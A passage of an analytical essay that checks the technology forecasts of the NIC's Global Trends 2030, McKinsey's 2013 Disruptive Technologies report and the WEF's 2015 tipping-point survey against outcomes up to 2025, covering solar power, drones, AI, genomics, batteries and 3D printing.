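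Micro-irrigation delivers water directly to the roots of plants. The NIC estimated that it would cost $2,500 to $5,000 per hectare over ten to fifteen years and expected this to prevent wide use in developing countries. The NIC was right about the cost but did not account for government subsidies. India equipped more than nine million hectares with micro-irrigation or sprinklers between 2015 and 2025 by paying about half of farmers' costs. China uses drip irrigation on a large scale for cotton in Xinjiang. Micro-irrigation is still rare in most of Africa.

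Global Trends 2030 was most clearly too optimistic about biofuel from non-food plants. The NIC expected large factories making ethanol from crop waste to open within a few years, and three opened in the United States in 2014 and 2015. All three had stopped production by 2020, because handling and breaking down tough plant material at scale cost far more than their owners had planned. ExxonMobil ended its long-running research into fuel from algae soon afterwards. Fuel from used cooking oil and animal fat did grow quickly, so the forecast was partly right, although the NIC had emphasised cellulose and algae.

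### Medicine and the body

Doctors now routinely sequence tumours to choose cancer drugs, and sequencing a person's genome costs a few hundred dollars. The NIC forecast this correctly, but it understated the cost of sequencing in 2012, writing that some techniques could already read a human genome for about $1,000. One manufacturer had promised that price for the end of the year, but the US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the actual cost at more than $5,000. The NIC also wrote that replacement kidneys and livers "could be developed by 2030". Surgeons have transplanted kidneys from genetically modified pigs into a small number of patients since 2024, but nobody has yet grown a working human kidney for transplant.

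The report's account of human augmentation is similarly confused about the present. The NIC wrote in the text that artificial limbs now matched or slightly exceeded human ones, but described their functionality as "limited" in a table. The table was correct, and its description still applies. A few dozen people have brain implants that let them control a computer, but no fully functional artificial arm or leg exists, and one is unlikely to be widely available by 2030. Hearing is an exception, since Americans have been able to buy hearing aids without a prescription since 2022, and some ordinary earphones now double as hearing aids.

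### Solar power

Global Trends 2030 cited two sets of forecasts for the cost of solar electricity. In one, coal and gas would remain cheaper for fifteen to twenty years, while in the other, solar panels would compete without subsidies within five to ten. The report did not choose between them, but its reasoning was closer to the first. It said that solar "might not reach a cost-competitive position in the next two decades" if strained budgets led governments to withdraw their support.

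The second forecast was right. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants, excluding subsidies and adjusted for inflation, fell from about 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about 4 cents in 2024. The 2024 cost was around 40 per cent below that of the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Solar had become competitive on this measure by about 2020, eight years after the report.

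The NIC's claim was conditional on governments withdrawing their support, which they never fully did, so it has arguably not been fully tested. China comes closest to a test. Its central government stopped subsidising new solar farms in 2021, though grid companies kept buying their electricity at a guaranteed price until 2025. Annual installations rose from about 55 gigawatts in 2021 to about 277 in 2024. The cost estimates also exclude subsidies, so they bear directly on whether solar could compete without them. The claim was wrong because it expected solar to become competitive later than it did.

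A simple rule would have predicted solar power's progress better than Global Trends 2030 did. For decades the price of solar modules had fallen by about 20 per cent each time the world's total installed capacity doubled. Capacity grew from about 100 gigawatts at the end of 2012 to about 2,200 at the end of 2024, which is roughly 4.5 doublings. The rule predicts that modules would cost 0.8^4.5, or about 37 per cent, of their 2012 price, but they fell to less than a fifth of it. So the rule was too pessimistic even with the correct capacity figures, which a forecaster in 2012 would have had to guess. But it would have been hard to use the rule and still expect solar to remain uncompetitive until the 2030s.

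The NIC seems to have underestimated alternative energy because it correctly expected a boom in American gas. It saw that hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which breaks up rock with high-pressure fluid, was transforming American energy. It wrote that the United States could be a major energy exporter by 2020, and the country became a net exporter in 2019. The NIC inferred that cheap gas would weaken the push for alternatives, in a passage titled "Alternatives—The Weak Player in the Natural Gas Explosion". It cited an International Energy Agency baseline scenario in which solar provided 2 per cent of supply in 2050, evidently meaning electricity. Solar had passed that share by 2019.

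The NIC's other reservation, that solar could not fully replace other sources without efficient storage, was sound, because solar plants produce nothing at night. It thought solar thermal plants, which store heat in molten salt, might have an advantage because heat is cheaper to store than electricity. Instead, lithium-ion batteries became so cheap that developers now build them beside solar farms, and few companies build solar thermal plants. Solar still does not fully replace other sources, and its price per kilowatt-hour leaves out the cost of supplying power at night.

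### 3D printing

The NIC's forecast for 3D printing, or additive manufacturing, was modest. A printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design, so a factory saves the cost of moulds and special tools, but each object takes longer to make. The NIC expected printing to replace some mass production by 2030, mainly for short runs or where customers would pay for individual designs. It thought cost and the quality of materials would limit its use, and that any change in working patterns might be slow.

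Events have closely matched the report's forecast for 3D printing. General Electric began printing fuel nozzle tips for jet engines in the mid-2010s and had made 100,000 by 2021. Each tip is a single piece that replaces about twenty parts. In 2025 Apple began mass-producing titanium cases for some of its watches by 3D printing. Dentists and hearing aid makers rely on printing for custom-fitted products, though some did so before 2012, so the NIC deserves no credit for predicting those uses.

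The 3D-printing industry is still small. According to the annual *Wohlers Report*, its worldwide revenue grew from about $2 billion in 2012 to about $15 billion in 2024. Manufacturing as a whole adds about $16 trillion a year to the world economy. The NIC's claim holds because the NIC wrote only that 3D printing would begin to replace conventional manufacturing.

The NIC was less reliable about the social effects of 3D printing. It wrote that cheap machines and online stores of designs "could democratize manufacturing", and it imagined large numbers of tiny factories like the workshops of medieval guilds. It thought developing countries could benefit greatly by printing goods instead of importing them. Good home 3D printers now cost a few hundred dollars, and hobbyists and small businesses use them, but hardly any household or poor country makes a large share of its goods this way. For most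 products a moulded part is still cheaper. The NIC hedged all these statements with "could", so they are too vague to score, but readers who overlooked the hedges would have been misled.

The pages on 3D printing also leave out weapons, which is odd because the council was worried about individuals gaining access to lethal technology. In May 2013 an American activist, Cody Wilson, published the design of a 3D-printable pistol. Rebels in Myanmar have since fought with partly printed guns.

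### Precision weapons and cheap drones

The report's best forecasts are about precision weapons and armed drones. In the section on conflict, the NIC wrote that commercial imagery and nearly universal access to satellite navigation were speeding the spread of precision-strike capabilities to states and non-state groups. It expected these capabilities to be "widespread by 2030". In the technology section, under autonomous vehicles, it warned that terrorists could use civilian drones to deliver explosives. In one of the four scenarios, small militias have precise weapons that can hit targets "a couple hundred miles away".

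All this had happened well before 2030. Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones during the battle of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and armed groups in Myanmar, Colombia, Mexico and the Sahel have adopted the method. From late 2023 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, attacked more than a hundred merchant ships with drones and missiles. In July 2024 one of their drones killed a man in Tel Aviv, over a thousand miles away. More than thirty states have bought the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone that costs far less than a fighter aircraft.

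The claim proved correct, and it deserves more credit than most because the NIC made it with some confidence and gave a reason. That reason was only half right. Commercial parts explain the hobby drones, but the Houthis' long-range weapons depend on Iranian designs and components, so a state was responsible for much of the spread.

Global Trends 2030 also took too narrow a view of who would use cheap drones. It noted that armed forces already used drones to spy and to launch missiles, but it described low-cost models as tools for surveying land, helping farmers and inspecting power lines. The attackers it imagined using cheap drones were terrorists and insurgents. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine and Russia turned small drones costing a few hundred dollars into one of their main weapons, and Ukraine alone made about two million in 2024. The report did not anticipate armies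 using up drones like ammunition. It came closest when it doubted that expensive missile defences could keep pace with growing numbers of incoming missiles. That became an urgent problem in the Red Sea, where navies fired interceptors costing a million dollars or more at drones costing a few tens of thousands.

### One mention of artificial intelligence

*Global Trends 2030* uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" once, on page 85, and never uses "machine learning" or "neural network". The phrase appears in a discussion of big data, which notes that organisations were accumulating data much faster than they could use it. Ideally, "artificial intelligence, data visualization technologies, and organizational best practices" would evolve until people got the right information at the right time without being overloaded. The NIC considered it "highly uncertain" how fast, "or even whether", this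 would happen.

A few other passages touch on the subject without naming it. The NIC noted that internet companies already used large data sets for image recognition, translation and natural language processing. It called technology development the biggest constraint on robots outside factories, because researchers still had to improve the machines' ability to understand the world and handle the unexpected. In the report's most far-sighted sentence, the NIC wrote that, given enough data, bots (programs that run automated tasks online) "could manage complex and persistent tasks on behalf of individuals". This fairly describes the AI agents of 2026, but it is only one bullet point, and the NIC did not predict there that such programs would be able to hold a conversation or write software.

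In the autumn of 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual contest to recognise the contents of photographs. The network got five guesses per picture, and all five were wrong for about 15 per cent of pictures, against 26 per cent for the next best entry. The result led much of the field to adopt deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data. Today's AI systems developed from this approach.

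The NIC can't fairly be blamed for missing the contest, because the results came out in the autumn, when the team was finishing its December report. But there had been earlier signs. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Apple put a voice assistant on its phones, and in June 2012 newspapers reported that a Google network had learned to recognise cats from unlabelled video. The NIC also had access to people working in the field, since reviews of the draft were hosted by Google and by Numenta, a small Californian company trying to build machine intelligence modelled on the brain.

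The omission still counts against the report, because more knowledge of AI would have changed its conclusions. The NIC was choosing the technologies that would shape the world economy and military affairs by 2030, and it gave quantum computing, which it called a "wild card", more attention than AI. Its views on work would also have been different. It expected automation to threaten low-skilled and semi-skilled factory workers, but it saw the pressure on "once-safe high-end employment" as coming from skilled people in emerging economies rather than from software that could do office work.

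A full page on AI would have shown officials that the field was worth watching, even if its forecasts were bad. They might well have been, since many AI researchers in 2012 would also have thought rapid progress unlikely. The 2017 and 2021 editions gave AI much more attention.

### The review of earlier editions, and whether it helped

Before starting work, the NIC commissioned an academic study of its four previous editions, and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, hosted a workshop on their record. The NIC published only a summary. According to the NIC's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, the reviewers found that the editions "correctly foresaw the direction of the vectors", with China rising and Russia declining. But China's power had grown faster than forecast each time, and the four reports left a strong impression that the NIC's analysts "tend toward underestimation of the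 rates of change".

The reviewers also asked for more attention to crises and discontinuities, to ideology, to the role of the United States, and to the indirect consequences of events. The NIC replied that it would let readers judge how well it had met these challenges.

The NIC accepted the criticism about the speed of change in general terms. It wrote that change would accelerate, and it printed a chart of how long inventions had taken to reach a quarter of the American population: 46 years for electricity, 13 for the mobile phone and 7 for the World Wide Web. Its forecasts for particular technologies did not reflect this view. They were too slow for solar power and AI, probably the two most consequential technologies of the period, and too fast for GM rice, autonomous tractors, cellulosic fuel and the fall in data storage prices.

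China, the reviewers' own example, shows how hard the correction was. The NIC now wrote that China would probably have the largest economy a few years before 2030. With output adjusted for each country's prices, its model put the date at 2022, but China had passed the United States by the mid-2010s. At market exchange rates the model put it near 2030, which was very probably too early, because China's economy was still only about two-thirds the size of America's in 2025.

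So this edition did not correct the bias that the reviewers had found. A general instruction to expect faster change could not have corrected it either, because it would have improved the solar forecast but made the rice forecast worse. The NIC needed a way to tell which technologies were likely to speed up, and past prices offered one for solar.

The advice about discontinuities had more effect. The NIC added a list of eight "Black Swans", potentially very disruptive events, and the first was a severe pandemic. The report described an easily transmissible new respiratory pathogen that could spread worldwide in less than six months, and it gave the bat coronavirus behind SARS as an example of how such diseases begin. Covid-19 emerged seven years later. The other seven entries, none of them a technological breakthrough, included the collapse of the euro, solar storms and a sudden retreat of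 American power.

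## McKinsey's disruptive technologies (2013)

In May 2013, five months after *Global Trends 2030* appeared, MGI published *Disruptive Technologies*, by James Manyika and five colleagues. They wrote for executives and officials who had to decide which new technologies deserved attention. *The disruptive dozen*, an article about the findings (Brynjolfsson, Manyika and McAfee, 2013), gave an example of how such decisions can go wrong. In the late 1990s many people believed that online marketplaces for businesses would transform commerce. Entrepreneurs founded more than 1,500 of them, and most soon disappeared.

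MGI gave numerical estimates about technology, nearly all for 2025, whereas the NIC had mostly described it in words. Most of MGI's checkable claims can therefore now be judged conclusively.

### How MGI chose twelve technologies

MGI started with more than 100 candidates from academic journals, the business press, venture capital portfolios and interviews with experts. It kept those that met four criteria:

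- The technology is advancing rapidly, or breakthroughs are changing its price or performance.
- It could affect a wide range of people, companies and products.
- A large amount of money is at stake. Advanced robots, for example, could affect about $6 trillion a year in labour costs.
- Its effects could be disruptive, in that it could change how people live and work or move profits from some companies and countries to others.

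Three of these criteria concern the size of the possible effect, and the other concerns how fast the technology is improving. None covers how long customers, regulators and employers will take to accept the technology. The list was therefore likely to be a better guide to which technologies would be important than to when their effects would come.

MGI estimated a range of yearly economic impact for each of the twelve.

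| Technology | Potential impact in 2025 (trillions of dollars a year) |
|---|---|
| Mobile internet | 3.7–10.8 |
| Automation of knowledge work | 5.2–6.7 |
| Internet of things (connected sensors and machines) | 2.7–6.2 |
| Cloud computing | 1.7–6.2 |
| Advanced robotics | 1.7–4.5 |
| Autonomous and near-autonomous vehicles | 0.2–1.9 |
| Next-generation genomics | 0.7–1.6 |
| Energy storage | 0.1–0.6 |
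| 3D printing | 0.2–0.6 |
| Advanced materials | 0.2–0.5 |
| Advanced oil and gas exploration and recovery | 0.1–0.5 |
| Renewable energy | 0.2–0.3 |

The ranges add up to about $17–40 trillion, but MGI published a lower total of $14–33 trillion, presumably because some of the technologies overlap. For instance, much of what people do on their phones runs on cloud computers. MGI also warned that the table is not a ranking, because it had valued only some uses of each technology.

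### From workers to trillions

The calculation for the automation of knowledge work shows how MGI arrived at such figures. MGI defined knowledge work as tasks that require complex analysis, judgement or creative problem-solving. It counted more than 230 million knowledge workers worldwide, including clerks, teachers, engineers and managers. Employing them cost over $9 trillion a year.

MGI divided these workers into nine occupational groups. For each group it estimated how much work software could take over by 2025, and converted the result into full-time equivalents, the number of full-time workers needed to do that much work. The total came to 110–140 million. It then multiplied the full-time equivalents by the value of a worker's output. The published totals imply an average value of a little under $50,000 per worker:

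- low estimate: $5.2 trillion ÷ 110 million workers ≈ $47,000
- high estimate: $6.7 trillion ÷ 140 million workers ≈ $48,000

Clerical work contributed the most, at $1.1–1.3 trillion, and legal work the least, at $0.2–0.3 trillion.

The result of this multiplication depends almost entirely on the number of workers. The figure of 110–140 million is about half to three-fifths of the world's knowledge workers in 2013. Most of the software did not exist yet, so MGI's analysts and advisers could not derive the figure from past automation and had to rely on their judgement.

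The value per worker also depends on the assumption that the hours saved go into other work worth about as much. If a company replaces a clerk with the software and the clerk then spends a year unemployed, the economy gains much less than $47,000.

Oddly, MGI's range is much narrower for knowledge work than for autonomous vehicles, although it had more evidence about the vehicles. The top estimate for knowledge work is only 1.3 times the bottom one, while for autonomous vehicles it is more than nine times. In 2013 Google's test cars had already driven hundreds of thousands of miles, but nobody had software that could do a manager's job. MGI did say that its estimates were not fully adjusted for risk or probability, so the ranges do not forecast where the outcome would probably fall.

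### Why the total can hardly be checked

The McKinsey Global Institute called its estimate of $14–33 trillion "neither predictive nor comprehensive" in the launch text that appears in The Living Library's *Disruptive technologies*. The figure measures potential economic impact, which is much broader than gross domestic product.

The main difference is consumer surplus, the gap between what people would pay for something and what they actually pay. If a driver would pay $10 a month for a map app and gets it free, the consumer surplus is $10 a month. GDP includes the advertising the app sells but not the driver's $10. MGI expected consumers to receive much of the value of its twelve technologies in this form. Brynjolfsson, Manyika and McAfee put the yearly value of online search at about $1 trillion and wrote that only a small part of it would go to search companies.

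World GDP rose from about $78 trillion in 2013 to about $117 trillion in 2025. MGI's range equals between a third and four-fifths of that increase. This comparison cannot refute the estimate, even though the share seems implausibly large for twelve technologies, because GDP omits the consumer surplus that MGI counted and nobody knows how much the economy would have grown without those technologies.

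Direct measurement of consumer surplus gives little help, because two reasonable methods differ so much that almost any total could be defended. In 2019 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published experiments in which they offered Americans money to give up online services. The median person wanted about $17,500 a year to do without search engines. If that held for every adult, search would be worth more than $4 trillion a year in the United States, four times Brynjolfsson's earlier figure for the whole world.

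The caveats also faded as people retold the estimate. *The disruptive dozen*, an article by Manyika and two others, stated that the combined impact "will reach $14-33 trillion by 2025", though it later described the economic potential as "exactly that – potential". It put the impact of the mobile internet at $10 trillion, near the top of a range that began at $3.7 trillion. In 2015 Manyika and two other McKinsey directors retold the list in a book, *No Ordinary Disruption*. *The 12 disruptive tech trends you need to know* (VanderMey, 2015) gives the book's figure for automated knowledge work as 140 million workers, without the lower estimate.

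The total is too vague to score, but the estimate for knowledge work can be scored because MGI valued it as extra output per worker, which should eventually appear in statistics on production or employment.

### The numbers for 2025

MGI's claims about physical quantities are easier to judge. Most come with a "could", but the amounts can still be scored.

| What MGI expected by 2025 | What happened | Verdict |
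|---|---|---|
| Solar and wind supply 15–16% of the world's electricity | About 17% | Held |
| 2–3 billion more people use the internet | About 3.3 billion more | Held |
| North American oil output rises by 100–200% | It rose by roughly 65–85% | Partly held |
| Sequencing a human genome takes an hour and costs $100 | Some suppliers quote $100, but a single genome still takes hours | Partly held |
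| Electric-car battery packs cost about $160 per kilowatt-hour | About $100 | Held |
| 5–20% of all driving is autonomous | Far below 1% | Failed (too early) |
| Software handles ordinary-language requests that call for judgement | Language models do this | Held |
| Software does the work of 110–140 million knowledge workers | Probably far less | Failed (too early) |

**Electricity.** Solar and wind supplied about 2 per cent of the world's electricity when MGI wrote, so its forecast of 15–16 per cent was bold. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by an energy think tank, puts solar output in 2025 at 2,778 terawatt-hours. World demand was 31,779 terawatt-hours, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), so solar's share was nearly 9 per cent. Wind produced slightly less than solar, and the two together supplied about 17 per cent.

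MGI's forecast for solar and wind combined was right, but its forecast for solar was much too low. It expected solar to generate between 1,330 and 1,570 terawatt-hours in 2025, and wind to generate more. Solar output reached the bottom of that range in 2022, and by 2025 it was 77 per cent above the top. If solar had generated 1,570 terawatt-hours in 2025, solar and wind together would have supplied only about 13 per cent of electricity. MGI made the same mistake as the NIC, though a smaller one.

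**Internet users.** About 2.7 billion people were online in 2013 and about 6 billion in 2025, so the increase was slightly above MGI's range.

Fracking and horizontal drilling, which lets a well run sideways through a layer of rock, were already raising US oil output quickly in 2013. US crude production doubled, from about 6.5 million barrels a day in 2012 to about 13.6 million in 2025. Canadian output also grew, but Mexico's fell by more than a third as its old fields declined. North American output as a whole rose by 65 to 85 per cent, depending on whether natural gas liquids are counted. MGI was right about the direction and much of the size of the increase, but it projected the pace of the early boom too far ahead. Oil prices more than halved after mid-2014, and investors later pressed drillers to pay dividends instead of drilling as many wells as they could.

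The 2015 book repeated a more successful forecast from the International Energy Agency, that the United States would be the world's largest oil producer by 2020. The country became the largest producer of crude oil in 2018.

**Genomes.** The best public series on sequencing costs comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Its last figure, for 2022, is about $525 per human genome, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*, and includes labour and the cost of the machines. Later evidence comes mostly from companies with a commercial interest. *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024), from the sequencing-machine maker Complete Genomics, refers to a "Sub-$100 Genome". Such prices generally cover only the chemicals, on a large machine running at full capacity, so a hospital or laboratory pays more.

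MGI's forecast of sequencing a genome in an hour has come true as an average but not for a single patient. The largest machines can read more than 20,000 genomes a year, or over two an hour, but they process many samples at once over a day or two. The fastest specialist teams still need about four hours to read one patient's genome, and a faster result matters when a newborn is in intensive care.

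Cheaper sequencing was expected to bring large medical benefits. VanderMey quotes the 2015 book's prediction that treatments based on genomics "will extend patients' lives by between six months and two years in 2025". The prediction doesn't specify which patients, so it is too vague to score. Genomic tests have helped some cancer patients live years longer, while others have gained no extra time.

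**Batteries.** McKinsey expected the price of an electric car's lithium-ion battery pack to fall from $500–600 per kilowatt-hour to about $160 in 2025. According to the research firm BloombergNEF, the average price fell below that level around 2019, and by 2025 it was about $100 for electric cars.

A 2015 book by McKinsey directors was more cautious about battery prices, although they were already falling fast. According to VanderMey, the book suggested that pack prices could fall by a third in ten years, but they fell by about three-quarters. Grid batteries have recently become cheaper even faster. Ember estimates that their cost fell by 20 per cent in 2024 and by another 45 per cent in 2025, when the world installed about 250 gigawatt-hours of them, enough to move 14 per cent of the year's new solar output from midday to other hours.

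MGI's estimate for autonomous vehicles assumed that 5 to 20 per cent of all driving would be autonomous in 2025. Driverless taxis covered a tiny fraction of one per cent of the distance people drove that year.

Millions of cars can now steer themselves on a motorway while the driver watches, and MGI's heading did include "near-autonomous" vehicles. But much of the value MGI calculated came from time that drivers would get back, and someone who has to watch the road gets very little back. The 2015 book's prediction was vaguer and less likely to be wrong. VanderMey quotes it as saying that by 2025 the "driverless revolution" could be "well underway".

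MGI's forecasts were most accurate for quantities that were already following a steady trend. It underestimated how fast solar and battery costs would continue to fall. It was too optimistic about self-driving cars, which had no sales history to extrapolate from and whose errors can be fatal.

### Automation of knowledge work

The NIC's December 2012 report mentioned artificial intelligence once. MGI gave it most of a chapter and the highest minimum value of any technology on its list. This was an unusual judgement for 2013, and the chapter is specific enough to compare with what followed.

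MGI expected people to be able to ask a computer for something as they would ask a colleague. A manager could ask in ordinary words how a product was selling in some market, instead of giving the job to an assistant or the IT department. Software would read legal documents to find the ones relevant to a lawsuit, suggest diagnoses and treatments to doctors, answer customers' calls and adapt lessons to each pupil. VanderMey's summary of the 2015 book adds sports reporting to these tasks. Brynjolfsson, Manyika and McAfee wrote that machines were increasingly able to do tasks that required "inferring meaning and making judgments".

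The prediction was right about capability. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2025 language models could do all these things usefully, though their work still needed checking. They could also write and correct computer programs for hours at a time, which is more than the chapter described.

MGI named three causes of progress. Computers were becoming faster and cheaper, speech recognition was making them easier to talk to, and machine learning was letting them find patterns in large amounts of data without a programmer writing the rules. The chapter mentioned neural networks and deep learning only months after the ImageNet result that made deep learning famous. All three causes mattered, and computing power mattered a great deal.

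The chapter's main example, however, was Watson, an IBM system that had won a television quiz show. It broke a question into parts, searched a large store of text for possible answers, and scored each one using more than a hundred methods. Its engineers then had to adapt it to each new field. IBM and several hospitals tried to develop a version to advise cancer doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on its version before shelving it, and IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

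To build a language model, by contrast, developers train a single neural network to predict the next word, or part of a word, across an enormous quantity of text from the internet, books and computer code. To predict well, the network has to pick up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Further training, much of it based on people's ratings of its answers, teaches the network to follow instructions. Since 2017 most developers have used a design called the transformer, which lets the network weigh every word in a passage against every other.

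MGI expected a series of specialised tools, one for each occupation, that learned from the records of a single field, such as twenty years of legal cases or data on how chemicals react. But the same language model can help a lawyer, a teacher and a programmer, so developers did not have to repeat the work for each occupation. MGI also expected these systems to improve continually as they processed more data. Most language models instead stop learning when their training ends, and they improve when the developer releases a new version.

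The specialised route did produce one outstanding success, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. In 2020 the system, trained mainly on known protein structures, predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as many laboratory experiments. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

MGI was also wrong about which occupations would be affected first. It attributed only $0.4–0.5 trillion of the impact to IT workers, compared with $0.8–1.0 trillion to education. Programmers have adopted language models faster than almost any other profession, partly because the models learned from huge amounts of public code and partly because running a program shows whether it works. Teaching has changed less, although students use the models often.

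MGI's claim about impact fared much worse than its claim about capability. A survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that American workers who used generative AI in late 2024 saved 5.4 per cent of their working hours. If all 230 million knowledge workers in MGI's forecast had saved that much, the gain would equal about 12 million full-time workers, roughly a ninth of MGI's lower estimate. The real figure for 2025 may have been higher, because use was growing quickly, or lower, because many knowledge workers did not use such tools.

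This comparison is somewhat unfair to MGI, because its estimate covered all software, not just language models. Online forms, automated phone lines and better accounting programs also took over clerical work between 2013 and 2025, and nobody has added up how much. But a gain equivalent to 110 million workers, in occupations MGI could name, would have been hard to miss in the statistics of rich countries, where productivity mostly grew slowly. MGI moved its dates for the automation of work in 2017 and again in 2023.

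The capability arrived only about three years before the target date, which left companies very little time to buy the tools, learn where they make mistakes and reorganise work around them. MGI's method did not account for this delay. It estimated what software might be able to do in 2025, then valued the result almost as if employers would already be using it everywhere.

### The technologies that MGI left out

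MGI named ten technologies it had considered and rejected. Five came close to selection: next-generation nuclear fission, nuclear fusion, carbon capture and storage, advanced water purification, and quantum computing. MGI correctly thought they might become important but probably not by 2025. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but no fusion power plant exists. Carbon capture plants collect about 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a little over 0.1% of the world's emissions from energy and industry.

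The other five were widely discussed, but MGI thought their effect would be too small. They were private space flight, LED lighting, wireless charging, flexible displays and three-dimensional displays. MGI was right about the last three, which are either conveniences or still rare.

LED lighting probably deserved a place on the list. LEDs now make up about half of the lighting sold, and they use a fraction of the electricity of older bulbs. Without them, lighting would use something like 3,000 terawatt-hours a year. If LEDs save a third of that, they save about $120 billion a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than MGI's low estimate for oil and gas or energy storage. Both this estimate and MGI's are rough.

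MGI's omission of private space flight is harder to judge. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015 and now reuses boosters routinely. Its Starlink satellite internet service had about nine million subscribers at the end of 2025, and Ukraine's army depends on it. The company's revenue is still small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that MGI had in mind. The omission was therefore right on economic grounds, but private space flight did meet MGI's fourth criterion, disruption.

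Cryptocurrency was on neither list, although Bitcoin was four years old in 2013 and newspapers were already writing about it. All cryptocurrencies together were worth more than $2 trillion for much of 2025. The omission is still defensible, because that figure is a market value rather than a yearly benefit, and the benefit is hard to estimate.

Some of the largest surprises came from technologies on MGI's list of twelve. MGI based its estimate for advanced materials mainly on nanoparticles that would carry cancer drugs to tumours. The nanoparticles that mattered most were the tiny balls of fat that carried genetic instructions into cells in the Pfizer and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines. People have received billions of doses since late 2020.

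Artificial intelligence also has no entry of its own. MGI treated it as part of knowledge work automation, advanced robotics and autonomous vehicles, and estimated each separately. This division was sensible for a company deciding what to buy, but it obscured the possibility that one advance in machine learning could speed up all three. That has started to happen as developers build robots and driving systems on the same kinds of neural network as language models.

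## The World Economic Forum's survey of tipping points (2015)

Two years after MGI's analysts made their own estimates, the World Economic Forum (WEF) collected estimates from other people. Its council on the future of software had eighteen members, including Erik Brynjolfsson, who had co-written the article about MGI's twelve technologies. The members could list technologies they thought would matter, but they could not agree on what the world would look like as a result. "So, we decided to crowdsource the answer", wrote Derek O'Halloran, who ran the WEF's work on information technology.

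### How the survey worked

In March 2015 the council sent out a questionnaire about 21 "tipping points", which it defined as moments when a technological shift reaches mainstream society. Each had an observable threshold, such as the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver or 90 per cent of the population using smartphones. Respondents chose when they expected each threshold to be reached, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answered "never".

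The council received 816 responses from people the World Economic Forum described as executives and experts from the information and communications technology sector. According to O'Halloran, they ranged in age from their teens to their seventies, and their answers hardly differed by continent, age, sex or education. If so, the optimism in the results did not come only from executives with a commercial interest in the technology.

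For each threshold, the WEF published the average year in which respondents expected it to be reached and the share who answered "10 years" or less. The WEF presented that share as the share expecting the threshold to be reached by 2025.

The World Economic Forum (WEF) was inconsistent about whether these were predictions. In December 2014, responding to a complaint that its Davos meeting had missed the year's main events, it wrote that "we do not make predictions" (World Economic Forum, 2014). Nine months later, its press release announcing the survey, *Robots in the Boardroom and Other Technology Tipping Points* (2015), said that the survey "predicts dates" and described it as a snapshot of how likely each technology was to reach its tipping point in a given year.

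### Two thresholds reached out of 21

The 21 shares average 77 per cent. If they were probabilities, about 16 of the thresholds (0.77 × 21) should have been reached by 2025. The verdicts in the table apply to the end of that year. A near miss counts as a failure, since a threshold is either reached or not.

| Threshold | Expected it by 2025 (%) | Situation at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
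| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91.2 | Connected clothes are rare; perhaps 7% wear a smartwatch or fitness band | Failed |
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage, paid for by advertising | 91.0 | The main free services have limits | Failed |
| 1 trillion sensors online | 89.2 | About 20 billion connected devices, besides phones and computers | Failed |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5 | Robots dispensed drugs in American hospitals before the survey | Held |
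| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 85.5 | Far below 1% | Failed |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84.4 | About 74% of people are online | Failed |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84.1 | Some cars on sale have many printed parts; none is mostly printed | Partly held |
| First government replaces its census with big data | 82.9 | Several use official registers instead of a census | Partly held |
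| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7 | None | Failed |
| 5% of consumer products are 3D-printed | 81.1 | Far below 1% | Failed |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 80.7 | About 60% | Failed |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 78.8 | About 74% | Failed |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2 | About 0.001% | Failed |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4 | None | Failed |
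| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4 | Auditors use AI tools, but people sign the audits | Too vague to score |
| First government collects tax via a blockchain | 73.1 | A few accept tax payments in cryptocurrency through a middleman | Partly held |
| Over half of internet traffic to homes is for appliances and devices | 69.9 | Video makes up most of it | Failed |
| More trips worldwide by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2 | Private cars are far ahead | Failed |
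| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | 63.7 | No city has made them unnecessary through technology | Failed |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains | 57.9 | About 2.6% | Failed |
| First AI on a corporate board of directors | 45.2 | One, in Kazakhstan, since October 2025 | Held |

Of the survey's 21 forecasts, two were right, three were partly right, fifteen were wrong and one is too vague to score. In all fifteen wrong forecasts, the respondents expected the change too early. They did worse than the 1964 RAND panel, whose forecasts were right 16 per cent of the time by Bryce's scoring, though the two scorings used different rules.

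Eight of the thresholds required a single event, such as a first car, a first transplant or a first tax payment. All five predictions that held or partly held were among these. The other thirteen required a quantity to reach some level, usually across a whole country or the whole world, and none clearly did. Yet respondents were slightly more confident about these thirteen, at 79 per cent on average, than about the other eight, at 74 per cent.

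The partial successes are weak. Czinger, a Californian company, builds a sports car around a printed metal structure, but the car is expensive and made in tiny numbers. Ohio let businesses pay state taxes in bitcoin from November 2018, but a payment company converted the bitcoin to dollars for the state, so the payments used a blockchain for only part of the way. Ohio ended the scheme within a year, after very few businesses had used it.

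The threshold for audits is unclear because the WEF did not define what counts as AI "performing" an audit. The large accountancy firms now use software to examine all of a client's transactions, where auditors once checked a sample, but a human partner still takes responsibility for the audit opinion. The WEF discussed this threshold alongside Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

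### Events that had already happened

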